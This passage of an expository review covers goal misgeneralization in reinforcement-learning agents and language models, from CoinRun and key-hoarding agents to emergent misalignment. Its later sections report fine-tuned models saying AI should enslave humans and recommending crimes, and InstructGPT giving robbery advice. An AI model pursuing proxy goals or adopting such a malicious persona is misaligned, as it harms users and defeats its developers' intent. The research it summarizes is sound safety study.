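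In keys and chests, the agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels reversed that ratio. In the tests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying. Its reward was much lower than in training, but there is no failure rate to compare with the other games. In this game the proxy, collecting keys, is a step toward the intended goal. When chests are plentiful, an agent that concentrates on keys also opens many chests.

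### Collecting shields after the monsters have gone

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind found a similar failure in which the proxy is right for the first part of an episode and wrong for the rest. In their grid world, the agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points. If a monster runs into an agent with a shield, the monster and the shield disappear. The best plan is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone.

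One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps and another on episodes of 200 steps, and both were then tested on 200 steps. During the first 25 steps, monsters almost always remain, so "collect shields" and "collect shields while there are monsters" lead to nearly the same behavior. Later, trained agents have often destroyed every monster. The agent trained on shorter episodes kept collecting shields it no longer needed and got fewer apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200, because it had experienced the period without monsters.

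The agent's training contained evidence against the proxy, since apples had earned points and shields never had. But an agent that always preferred shields would still have scored well over 25 steps. The trained agent's behavior lay somewhere between always preferring shields and preferring them only when there were monsters. A neural network can end up with such a mixture, whereas a learner that returns one formula has to pick one of these descriptions.

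### How many distinguishing levels training needs

Abdel Sadek and colleagues had proved that a proxy can survive ordinary training if distinguishing levels are rare enough. Their experiments measured how rare that is in practice. They built three grid environments:

- Cheese in the corner: a mouse looks for cheese, which is in the top left corner in non-distinguishing levels and usually elsewhere in distinguishing ones.
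- Cheese on a dish: the maze also contains a dish. The cheese is on it in non-distinguishing levels and away from it in distinguishing ones.
- Keys and chests: there are 3 keys and 10 chests in the levels they treat as non-distinguishing, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the others.

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They also trained some agents on no distinguishing levels and others only on distinguishing levels. They then tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

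In "cheese in the corner" and "keys and chests", ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix, failed until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In "cheese on a dish", about 1% was enough, and much longer training lowered the threshold slightly. Below these thresholds, the agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels and earned a high return on the proxy goal in the tests, so their low scores on the intended goal were not a sign of general incompetence.

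The 2% that helped so much in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. Langosco and colleagues didn't test any share between zero and 2%, so the threshold could be lower even for CoinRun. A formula learner that must fit every example would need only one suitable example to discard a wrong formula, whereas ordinary training improves average reward, which a few failures barely affect.

Regret-seeking training is meant to give those failures more weight. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two ways of choosing high-regret levels. Prioritized level replay samples levels from the ordinary mix, keeps those with the highest estimated regret, and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL also makes small random changes to the levels it keeps and adds the changed levels if their regret is high. In the main experiments, none of these changes could turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one, so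 ACCEL could make variations of existing distinguishing levels but couldn't create the first one.

Both methods need to estimate regret, which requires an estimate of the best possible return in a level. One estimate used the highest return achieved on the level so far. The other used an algorithm that solved the level exactly, which is possible in a small grid but rarely in a realistic task.

In most cases, the methods picked distinguishing levels more often than chance, and the agents learned the intended goal where ordinary training failed. In the cheese-in-the-corner environment, every version worked with 1% distinguishing levels, and some worked with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret was the most reliable, working in all three environments at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, including 1 in 100,000.

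The exception was ACCEL in keys and chests, which did worse than ordinary training when it used the highest return so far to estimate regret. Suppose a level has 10 keys and 3 chests, and the agent has opened exactly one chest on every attempt. Its best return equals its latest one, so its estimated regret is zero, even though it could have opened all three. The estimate is least reliable in the very levels that matter, because an agent that hoards keys is unlikely to open several scarce chests by chance. ACCEL's freedom to change levels seems to have led it further in the wrong direction.

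Both methods failed in the main experiments when there were no distinguishing levels. In a further test, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL make changes that turned non-distinguishing levels into distinguishing ones, and it could then prevent the failure even when the original mix had none.

If the designer can't change the training levels, a language model may be another source of information. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, trained a maze agent for two-thirds of its 75 million steps, then gave GPT-4 Turbo samples of its behavior. In 80% of their queries, the model's response identified that the agent couldn't distinguish the cheese from its location. They then ran the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and used the model to pick the better run in each of about 1,800 pairs. They trained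 a new reward function on these judgments and used it to finish training the agent in the original mazes.

They tried this with 10 sizes of the region where the cheese could appear during training. The agent did better in the tests than an ordinary agent for seven sizes and about the same for the other three. It did no better when the cheese was always in the same place. Their method changed the reward but not the training mazes, where rewards for reaching the cheese and for reaching the corner still favor the same routes.

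### Which of the fitting goals an agent learns

These experiments test one proxy at a time. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, instead asked which features of a training goal an agent would pursue afterward. They trained agents to find an object in 8-by-8 mazes. Each object had one of three colors (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring), which made 12 possible goals. An agent that always finds a red cross could be looking for anything red, any cross, or only red crosses.

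Brown and Young trained twelve agents on one goal each, then trained copies of each agent further on each of eight red or black goals. This added 96 agents with two stages of training, for a total of 108. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

For the tests, the researchers added a new color, green, and two new shapes, bringing the total to 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. For each pair, they ran each agent 100 times in mazes containing both objects and counted how often it reached one object first, the other first, or neither within 200 steps. No choice was right or wrong, since the agents had learned to find only one object at a time.

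The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score for each agent, as in chess ratings, and used the gap between two scores to predict how often the agent would choose one object over the other. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of an agent's pairs and tested them on the rest. Across a larger set of nearly 300 agents, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of pairs, excluding those that were nearly even. These predictions relied on the agent's other choices, so the figure doesn't measure how well anyone could predict its choices from its training.

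On average, the shape of the training goal influenced later choices more than its color. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, the color of the maze walls, had the weakest. But which feature mattered more depended on the goal. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

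Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite of the average pattern when their agent chose the yellow gem over the red line. The two experiments used different networks and different objects, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Neither "networks prefer shape" nor "networks prefer color" is a reliable selection rule, and a preference between one pair of objects is weak evidence about another pair.

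Earlier goals also continued to influence an agent after it trained on a new one. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still favored blue objects and diamonds, much more than an agent that trained only on the red cross. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new goal's other feature. For example, when an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross, the second stage mainly strengthened its preference for red, and it didn't value crosses nearly as much as an agent that trained on the red cross from the start. An agent that already goes to red objects will find the red cross anyway, so there is little pressure to learn about its shape.

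The order of training therefore affects the result when goals share a feature. By contrast, a learner that picks the shortest formula consistent with all its demonstrations has the same candidate formulas whatever order the demonstrations come in.

### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young's model, latent policy gradients, predicts an agent's choices from its list of training goals. It represents the agent with 10 parameters, compared with 4.8 million in the agent's own network, and updates them in a simplified simulation of training.

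1. It describes each object by a vector φ with 10 entries, one for each color and shape. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and 0 everywhere else.

2. It gives the agent a vector w of 10 hidden numbers, and calculates the value of an object as v = φ · Sw. The matrix S, which is the same for all agents, determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the others. An object's value is simply the value of its color plus the value of its shape.

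3. It turns values into choices. In a maze with objects a and b, the predicted probability of reaching a first is e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1). The 1 stands for reaching neither.

4. It simulates a training stage with a single object by changing w in small steps to increase p + τh(p). Here p = e^v / (1 + e^v) is the probability of reaching the goal, and h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is largest when p is one-half. The second term keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. If a maze also contains a distractor, an object with no effect on reward, the calculation of p includes its value too.

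5. For a second stage, it starts from the w that the first stage produced and repeats the process with the new goal.

6. It compares the predicted choices with those of real agents and adjusts S, τ and the starting value of w to reduce the error. There are 57 such numbers in all, shared by every agent.

The slope in step 4 shows how the simulation works when there is no distractor. It is

(1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ.

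The first two factors are scalars, so w moves in the direction set by the goal's features. The goal's value rises until it reaches 1/τ, where the slope is zero. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the final value is about 1.43 and the probability of reaching the goal is about 81%. Each complete stage moves w to the nearest point where the current goal has this value, which leaves much of the earlier training in place.

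The matrix SSᵀ determines how much of the increase goes to each feature. Its fitted entries are 4.516 for red with itself, 8.882 for cross with itself, and −0.414 for red with cross. Training on a red cross therefore raises the value of "cross" by 8.882 − 0.414 for every 4.516 − 0.414 it adds to "red", a ratio of about two to one. The table applies the fitted numbers to four training histories. All values start at zero for simplicity, and each stage runs until the value stops rising.

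| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.20 |
| Red cross | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.97 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

The model reproduces the main observations. The agent trained on the red cross values its shape more than its color, and the agent trained on the red diamond values its color more. In the third row, the diamond keeps nearly all its value after the second stage. Red gains value, and the cross ends with just over a third of the value it has when the agent trains on it alone. Reversing the order of the stages more than doubles the final value of the cross.

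The values also predict choices between objects the agent has never seen. After the agent trains on the red cross alone, a blue cross has a value of about 0.90 and a red ring about 0.35. The model predicts that the agent will reach the blue cross first 50% of the time, the red ring first 29% of the time and neither 21% of the time.

To test the model, Brown and Young added 190 agents trained with distractors, for a total of 298. The model correctly predicted the direction of 87.71% of clear preferences with "neither" counted as an outcome, and 79.03% without it. They had fitted the model to these same agents, but its average error rose only from 0.151 to 0.153 on agents left out of the fitting. A model that assigned equal probability to every outcome had an error of 0.368. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, the model still predicted the choices of agents with two stages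 much better than chance.

A version that considered only the last training goal did much worse, with 77.28% of directions correct. A version that included every goal but ignored their order got 87.10% correct, almost as good as the full model. So an agent's earlier goals matter a lot, but in this data set their order usually matters much less than one would expect from the red cross and red diamond.

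For these agents, the model comes close to a written selection rule. But Brown and Young could write it only after measuring the choices of many trained agents, and they had picked the colors and shapes themselves. They used one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its color and shape values, so it can't represent an agent that seeks red crosses but not other red objects or other crosses.

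### Keeping two goals open

A designer can try to keep more than one candidate goal instead of predicting which one an agent will learn. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues did this in *CoinRun* with ACE, a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI. They trained an agent in levels with the coin at the right end. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without reward, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each.

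ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two reward functions. Both fitted the training rewards, but one corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. One version of the agent, which Armstrong and colleagues call prudent, maximized the average of the two. For another version, a person looked at two images, each of a situation that one of the reward functions rated highly, and picked the correct one. That agent then trained on the chosen reward function for 100,000 steps in the new levels.

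They tested the agents on 50,000 new levels and compared them with a simple program that always moved or jumped to the right.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always go right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Average of two rewards | 65.42% |
| One human choice between two rewards | 71.70% |

The human's choice works like a single label in the formula example, where approving "coin only" rules out F e. It was enough because ACE had already reduced the possibilities to two, one of which was right. If both had been wrong, choosing between them wouldn't have helped. The prudent agent resembles a planner that tries to satisfy several formulas at once, and it also had to spend effort reaching the end of the level.

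Armstrong and colleagues present this as a solution to the CoinRun problem, but the best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Their figures don't show how often it died or got stuck on the way. In one example, though, it turned back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the wall. The method also needs images from the new levels before the agent acts there in earnest, which isn't possible if the first mistake would be serious.

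### Asking for help

An agent could also act on its learned goal but ask for help in unfamiliar situations. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun. They trained one agent with the coin at the end and an expert agent with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the expert chose its next action.

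The agent could ask for help when it was uncertain, and its uncertainty was measured in five ways, all based on the probabilities it gave to its possible actions. One method had it ask whenever its most probable action had an unusually low probability. With each method, the agent got the coin more often than it did without help, even when it asked rarely. But it mostly asked after it had reached the far wall and found no coin there, and seldom when it came to the coin in the middle of the level.

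A weakness of measuring uncertainty through actions is that an agent can assign high probability to jumping right even when nobody knows whether its goal is the coin or the end of the level. Unlike Roy and Huang's formula learner, the CoinRun agent has no list of remaining candidate goals to compare.

Trinh and colleagues therefore tried a program that detects unusual observations, using either the raw image or the agent's internal representation of it. The internal representation worked better, but asking the expert for help at random did about as well, and clearly better than the five methods based on actions. This is probably because random requests are spread over the whole level, so the expert often steps in before the agent has passed the coin.

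To find out how much better a method could do, the researchers trained two more programs to decide when to call the expert, this time in the test levels. Both did far better than calling the expert at random. The program that received the raw image called the expert in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program that received the agent's internal representation called the expert in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. The second program seemed to call the expert near ledges, where coins often lay, regardless of the coin itself.

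Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect and concerns only the layer just before the network's output, but it fits the earlier finding that the critic's predictions barely depended on the coin. If the conclusion is right, the agent resembles a formula learner whose list of propositions includes e but not c.

Several of the same researchers later turned the question into a benchmark in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025). It tests when agents should act alone and when they should hand over control to an expert in a range of changed environments. The agents have no contact with the expert during training. For language model agents, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can improve decisions about when to ask. Agents trained only on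 database queries also got better at asking in software engineering tasks, and vice versa.

### What a few test levels can reveal

An agent's success rate can be misleading about its goal. The standard agent in *CoinRun* got the coin in 59% of the test levels, but the program that always went right got it in 55.5%, because the coin often lay in its path. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the standard agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and lava. To interpret a success rate, an experimenter needs to know how often an agent with the proxy goal would succeed by accident.

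Failures need similar care, because an agent that dies on the way to the coin may still have been trying to reach it. Langosco and colleagues therefore counted separately how often agents died or got stuck in levels like those from training. An agent that passes a coin within easy reach and runs on to the end gives much stronger evidence that it isn't pursuing the coin. One such run could be a mistake, but a consistent pattern rules out the coin as a good description of its goal.

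The pattern doesn't show what goal the agent has instead. In ordinary CoinRun levels, "go to the wall" and "keep moving right" fit the agent's behavior equally well, and it took a level with a permeable wall to tell them apart. There may be others that no one has thought to test. Testing an agent on only a few levels may also miss variation in its behavior. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents on 122 mazes that differed only in the position of the cheese, and some agents succeeded only when the cheese was in certain places.

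Repeated success in random test levels puts an upper limit on an agent's likely failure rate. If an agent gets the coin in all 300 random test levels, its failure rate in levels of that kind is probably below 1%, since an agent that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 300. But this limit applies only to levels of that kind. If none of the 300 contained another round yellow object, the agent might be looking for round yellow objects in general.

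For some agents, an experimenter can examine the policy as well as the behavior. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents whose policy is a decision tree, a series of if-then rules that a person can follow from observation to action. Before testing one of these agents in a changed environment, Marton could tell from its tree that it hadn't learned the intended goal.

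## Experiments with language models

Researchers can run the coin-and-exit test on language models after writing down both hypotheses as rules that agree on every training example but disagree in the test. These two rules are never the whole version space because, as *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) points out, any finite set of training strings extends to longer strings in infinitely many valid ways.

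### Two rules for forming a question

English speakers turn "The dogs that can't swim will bark" into a question by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, which gives "Will the dogs that can't swim bark?" Moving whichever auxiliary comes first would give "Can't the dogs that swim will bark?" Both rules give the same question for "The dogs will bark". Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences that separate the two rules but learn the right one anyway, so they must have an innate preference for rules based on sentence structure.

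McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, gave neural networks the same problem. They generated sentences from a small grammar with 75 words, and a marker at the end of each sentence indicated whether the network should copy it or turn it into a question. During training, the networks only had to copy sentences with a clause attached to the subject, like the one about dogs that can't swim, so every question in training fit both rules.

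In the tests, the networks had to form questions from the withheld kind of sentence. They often garbled the later words, so McCoy and colleagues scored only the first word, which shows which auxiliary the network moved. In a parallel experiment on verb tense, a verb could agree with either its subject or the nearest noun before it. The table gives the share of test items on which each network followed sentence structure, as the median over 100 copies of that network.

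| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no attention | 2% | 4% |
| GRU, no attention | 1% | 4% |
| GRU, attention by position | 78% | 0% |
| Simple recurrent network, attention by content | 64% | 0% |
| Tree-based network | 99% | 94% |

The first four networks read a sentence one word at a time and differ in how they update their memory. Attention gives a network access to every input word as it produces each output word. These details have no obvious connection to grammar, yet they changed which rule the network followed. Part of the reason may be that a GRU keeps its memory values within a fixed range, which makes counting words harder. When McCoy and colleagues removed that limit from the GRU with attention by position, its score on questions fell from 78% to 54%. When they added a limit to the matching LSTM, its score rose from 5% to 43%.

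Only the tree-based network followed sentence structure in both tasks, and the researchers had built the correct grammatical analysis of each sentence into its computation. With incorrect trees, its score on questions fell to 5%. When the training examples fit only one question rule, both the tree-based network and an ordinary GRU learned that rule, whichever it was. Since both networks could learn either rule, the difference between them after training on ambiguous examples came from inductive bias.

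### Copies that differ only by chance

Networks with the same architecture can generalize differently. McCoy and colleagues trained copies of the simple recurrent network in the table that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. Their scores on questions ranged from 17% to 90%.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found a similar spread in BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of ordinary text. They fine-tuned 100 copies, training each one further to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small added classifier. On new sentence pairs like those in training, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

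One proxy rule for this task is to answer "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. It wrongly gives "yes" for "The judge thanked the clerk" and "The clerk thanked the judge". On such pairs, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%; guessing would have scored 50%. A copy that scored 0% gave the proxy's answer every time. Even the best copy gave it about a third of the time, so it hadn't fully learned the intended rule. McCoy and colleagues think training has many possible end points that are equally good for the network.

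In later experiments, the copies fell into more distinct groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on the question task. They trained 80 copies per setting, each with a different random seed. The training questions always fit both rules, but they varied the other sentences. Some had a clause in the middle, which favors the rule based on structure, and others had a clause at the end, which favors moving the first auxiliary. When 10% of these sentences had a clause in the middle, some copies scored 0% on the test questions and the others scored between 80% and 100%. Some copies still scored 0% when all of these sentences had a clause in the middle.

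Larger networks tended to follow one rule consistently, but they did not all follow the same rule. When 90% of the sentences favored structure, three-layer networks scored around 70% and followed neither rule reliably. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but a few scored 0%.

A developer who trains only a few copies could easily miss this. If four seeds in five lead to the intended rule, all three of three copies will pass the test about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Training loss, the usual measure of how well a network fits its data, may not reveal the problem. In a parallel experiment, Zhao and colleagues partly reset a larger model 80 times and retrained it on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. The copies' test results split into groups, but their training losses formed a single smooth cluster.

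Ordinary text contains more varied evidence about grammar than these artificial training sets do. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) reports that Transformers trained on only 10 million words preferred correct sentences to incorrect ones more often than chance. But even models trained on 100 million words remained close to chance on questions formed from sentences with certain relative clauses, such as "the dog that the cat chased".

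### A third rule for bracket strings

Formal languages allow a closer comparison with formula inference because the examples are strings of symbols and the candidate rules are exact. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers to accept or reject strings of round brackets. Two rules fit all one million training strings. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. The test strings satisfied the counting rule but not the nesting rule.

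All 270 networks scored at least 99% on new strings of the training kind. On the test strings, most of them matched one rule or the other. A small third group accepted all strings that began with an opening bracket and no others. These networks can't have used this shortcut alone in training, because it would have wrongly accepted about half the training strings that both rules reject. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is left over from an early stage of training, and that the networks later learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones.

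One rule can describe what these networks did in both settings: accept a string if it begins with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

| String | Kind | Counting | Nesting | Counting, and begins with an opening bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | training | accept | accept | accept |
| `(()` | training | reject | reject | reject |
| `())(` | test | accept | reject | accept |
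| `))((` | test | accept | reject | reject |

This combined rule fits all the training data. A program that listed conjunctions, as in the coin-and-exit example, would have found it if "begins with an opening bracket" had been among its clauses. Li and colleagues designed the experiment around two rules and found the third when they compared the networks' outputs across the test strings. If every test string had begun with a closing bracket, the third group would have appeared to have learned nesting. In experiments with networks, people write the list of candidate rules, and they may leave out the rule a network learned.

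Simplicity is also a poor guide to which rule a network will learn. In temporal logic, "begins with an opening bracket" is one proposition about the first step, whereas no LTL formula can count brackets in strings of unlimited length. For the Transformers, the easier rule depended on the network. One-layer networks never learned nesting. Weight decay, which discourages large weights, made networks with one or three layers more likely to learn counting, but made those with two layers more likely to learn nesting.

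Li and colleagues could often predict a network's group without using any test strings. On strings like those used in training, some networks had an attention pattern that tracked where nesting broke down, and these networks usually followed the nesting rule in the tests. Yet the most common version of this pattern interfered with applying the rule, since disabling it made the networks follow nesting more closely.

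### What pretraining leaves behind

The copies of BERT all shared the same pretraining, but Yang and Park (2026) varied it in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They trained 278 small Transformers, differing only in random seed, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, so a network could learn the map only from the statements. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network to calculate the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test examples mixed cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere.

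The networks' final pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another. After fine-tuning, the median network was 89% accurate on new examples from a single region. On mixed examples, the networks' best accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and 216 of the 278 showed no clear sign of generalizing. The fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less than the pretraining seed.

Yang and Park traced the difference to the networks' internal maps. Supplying the true coordinates of the cities throughout training raised accuracy on mixed examples from 17% to 90%, while supplying shuffled coordinates left it at 17%. They also tried to transfer the ability from a good network to two poor ones. Training the poor networks to match the good network's predictions on the pretraining text had no effect, but training them to match its internal activations raised their accuracy to 28% and 27%. In a larger language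 model with 160 million parameters, copying activations raised accuracy on a different reasoning test from about 26% to 40%.

A network that scores low on mixed cities may lack the necessary skill rather than have learned a rival rule. But the experiment shows that two networks can make similar predictions and then learn different things from the same new examples. Earlier training helped determine what the networks learned here, much as early goals outlasted later training in Brown and Young's maze agents.

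### Narrow examples and broad changes

Large language models can also learn from examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind gave their model Gopher examples of evaluating arithmetic expressions in which it had to ask for missing values. Gopher then asked questions even when nothing was missing. "Ask before answering" and "ask if a value is missing" both fit the examples. The team had chosen this task because they suspected that a model might learn to gather information for its own sake. They also tried news summaries, to see whether a model would learn that stating facts was important and then invent facts when summarizing essays that contained none. The model sometimes invented facts, but its behavior seemed erratic rather than skillful, so they left the case out of their paper.

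Researchers discovered emergent misalignment first and proposed explanations afterward. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Each answer was code with a security flaw, given without comment. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or recommending crimes. On a selected set of questions, it did this 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. The rate was about 50% for fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

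At least three readings fit the 6,000 examples: "write insecure code", "give users bad technical help" and "be malicious". The researchers had expected only the first. A model trained the same way on secure code didn't show the broad change, and neither did a model trained to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code models usually still refused such requests.

The effect also occurs without code. Betley and colleagues had a model continue number sequences under an instruction to be evil, then removed the instruction and used the sequences to fine-tune other models. The data often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The fine-tuned models gave harmful answers, most often when the questions were formatted like the training examples. Numbers generated without an instruction, or with an instruction to be helpful, had almost no such effect. In later work on "weird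 generalization", Betley and other researchers used harmless facts that together implied a particular persona. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, list this work among several cases in which individually innocent-looking examples led to broad changes.

Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralization because the harmful behavior is diffuse and doesn't seem to serve a goal. A model that gives harmful answers to 20% of questions isn't much like an agent that runs past the coin in level after level. In both cases, though, the training data didn't determine how the system would behave in other situations.

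The 20% figure also depends on the questions, and the original test had only eight. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark with 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They used it to test eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, leaving out items from the same subject area as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, and these controls showed almost no broad change. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviors had become worse, so a label such as "malicious" may cover several things that models learned. They fine-tuned each model only once on each dataset, so they couldn't tell how much of this variation was due to the random seed.

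### How explanations change the lesson

In one control for the insecure-code experiment, the training examples contained the same flawed code, but the user explicitly asked for code with security flaws, for example to use in a class. The model trained on these examples didn't become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues conclude that the intent implied by the assistant's answers matters, not just their content.

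Bayes' rule suggests why the request could matter so much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a helpful assistant writes flawed code for 1% of ordinary requests and 90% of requests for flawed code, while a malicious assistant does so for 90% of both. A flawed answer to an ordinary request is then 90 times as likely to come from the malicious assistant as from the helpful one, but a flawed answer to an explicit request is equally likely from either. A helpful model already fits the examples with explicit requests, so training on them should change it little.

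This calculation shows why the original examples are evidence against the model being a helpful assistant. It does not show why a model would become malicious rather than just learn to write flawed code, which fits the examples equally well. The control also does not show that a model would respond to a statement of the developer's purpose, because it changed what the user wanted and therefore whether the answer was harmful.

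McCoy, Frank and Linzen tried two ways of adding information to an ambiguous task. Marking each sentence's grammatical structure with brackets raised an ordinary GRU's score on questions from 1% to 35%, but didn't help with tense. They also trained networks on both tasks together, with clear evidence for the structural rule in only one of them. The score on tense rose from 4% to 17% when tense was the ambiguous task, and to 99% once the sentences in both tasks contained auxiliary verbs. Clear evidence from tense hardly helped when questions were the ambiguous task.

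According to McCoy, Frank and Linzen, the rise to 99% came from direct practice for the tense test, because the question task included sentences to copy in which a verb agreed with a distant subject. On this explanation, the network did not have to learn a general principle from questions and apply it to tense. Additional data can therefore change what a network learns from ambiguous examples without the network inferring what the examples were meant to teach.

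### Why the broad reading might win

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and other researchers have argued that broad misalignment is easier for a model to learn than a narrow bad habit. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes a similar explanation, in which the broad solution fits the training data with lower loss, is more stable, and has more influence on the model's predictions about its original pretraining text. If so, the selection rule resembles a preference for short formulas, except that a formula's length depends on what the model has already learned. For example, human-written text contains many malicious characters but few who are helpful except that they write insecure code.

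*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers evidence that the broad reading is available before fine-tuning. It identifies a small set of directions in the original model's activations that four unrelated kinds of harmful training data share. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%.

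*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a rival explanation, that training on insecure code erodes the model's earlier training to behave well. But Betley and colleagues also found broad misalignment in a base model, which never had that earlier training. The base model answered every question with code, so they had to put the questions inside a programming task, where it is sometimes hard to tell a malicious answer from insecure code. Even so, erosion is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

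In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026; not the group that studied bracket strings) doubt that there is a single broad reading. They measured how close 822 test prompts were to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal activations. After fine-tuning, closer prompts drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with nearly zero in the original models. The −0.73 average is for groups of up to 20 prompts, at whichever layer gave the best result, so predictions for individual prompts would be less accurate. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no such pattern, which counts against the idea that fine-tuning simply switches a model to an evil persona.

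Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The code versions produced less misalignment than the advice versions, with an average drop of 52.5%. They also compared the internal directions associated with misalignment in models trained on different data. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. The similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

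This seems to conflict with the finding that four kinds of data share a set of directions, but both could be true. Two directions can lie in the same plane and still be at right angles, so a shared set could contain different directions for code and for medicine. The studies used different methods, and nobody has shown that this explanation is correct.

Coincidences in the data can also mislead the experimenter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover from misalignment after a few good examples and then to resist becoming misaligned again. But the good and bad answers in the training data differed in length, and once the researchers removed that difference, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. Length had played the same role as the exit square in the coin example, and the researchers hadn't initially considered it as an explanation.

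### What had the raters rewarded?

The researchers in these experiments knew what the training examples were, but it was unclear what InstructGPT's training had rewarded. OpenAI had trained this language model to be helpful, truthful and harmless, using people's ratings of its answers. It still answered harmful questions in detail, including one about the best ways to rob a grocery store. At first, this looked like goal misgeneralization to Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, who thought the model had learned to be helpful even where its designers wanted it to refuse.

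The DeepMind team then learned that OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness ahead of the other two aims during training. The raters might therefore have rewarded the robbery advice, and if so, the fault lay in the reward. The team asked InstructGPT's developers, who guessed that some raters would have given such answers high scores and others low ones.

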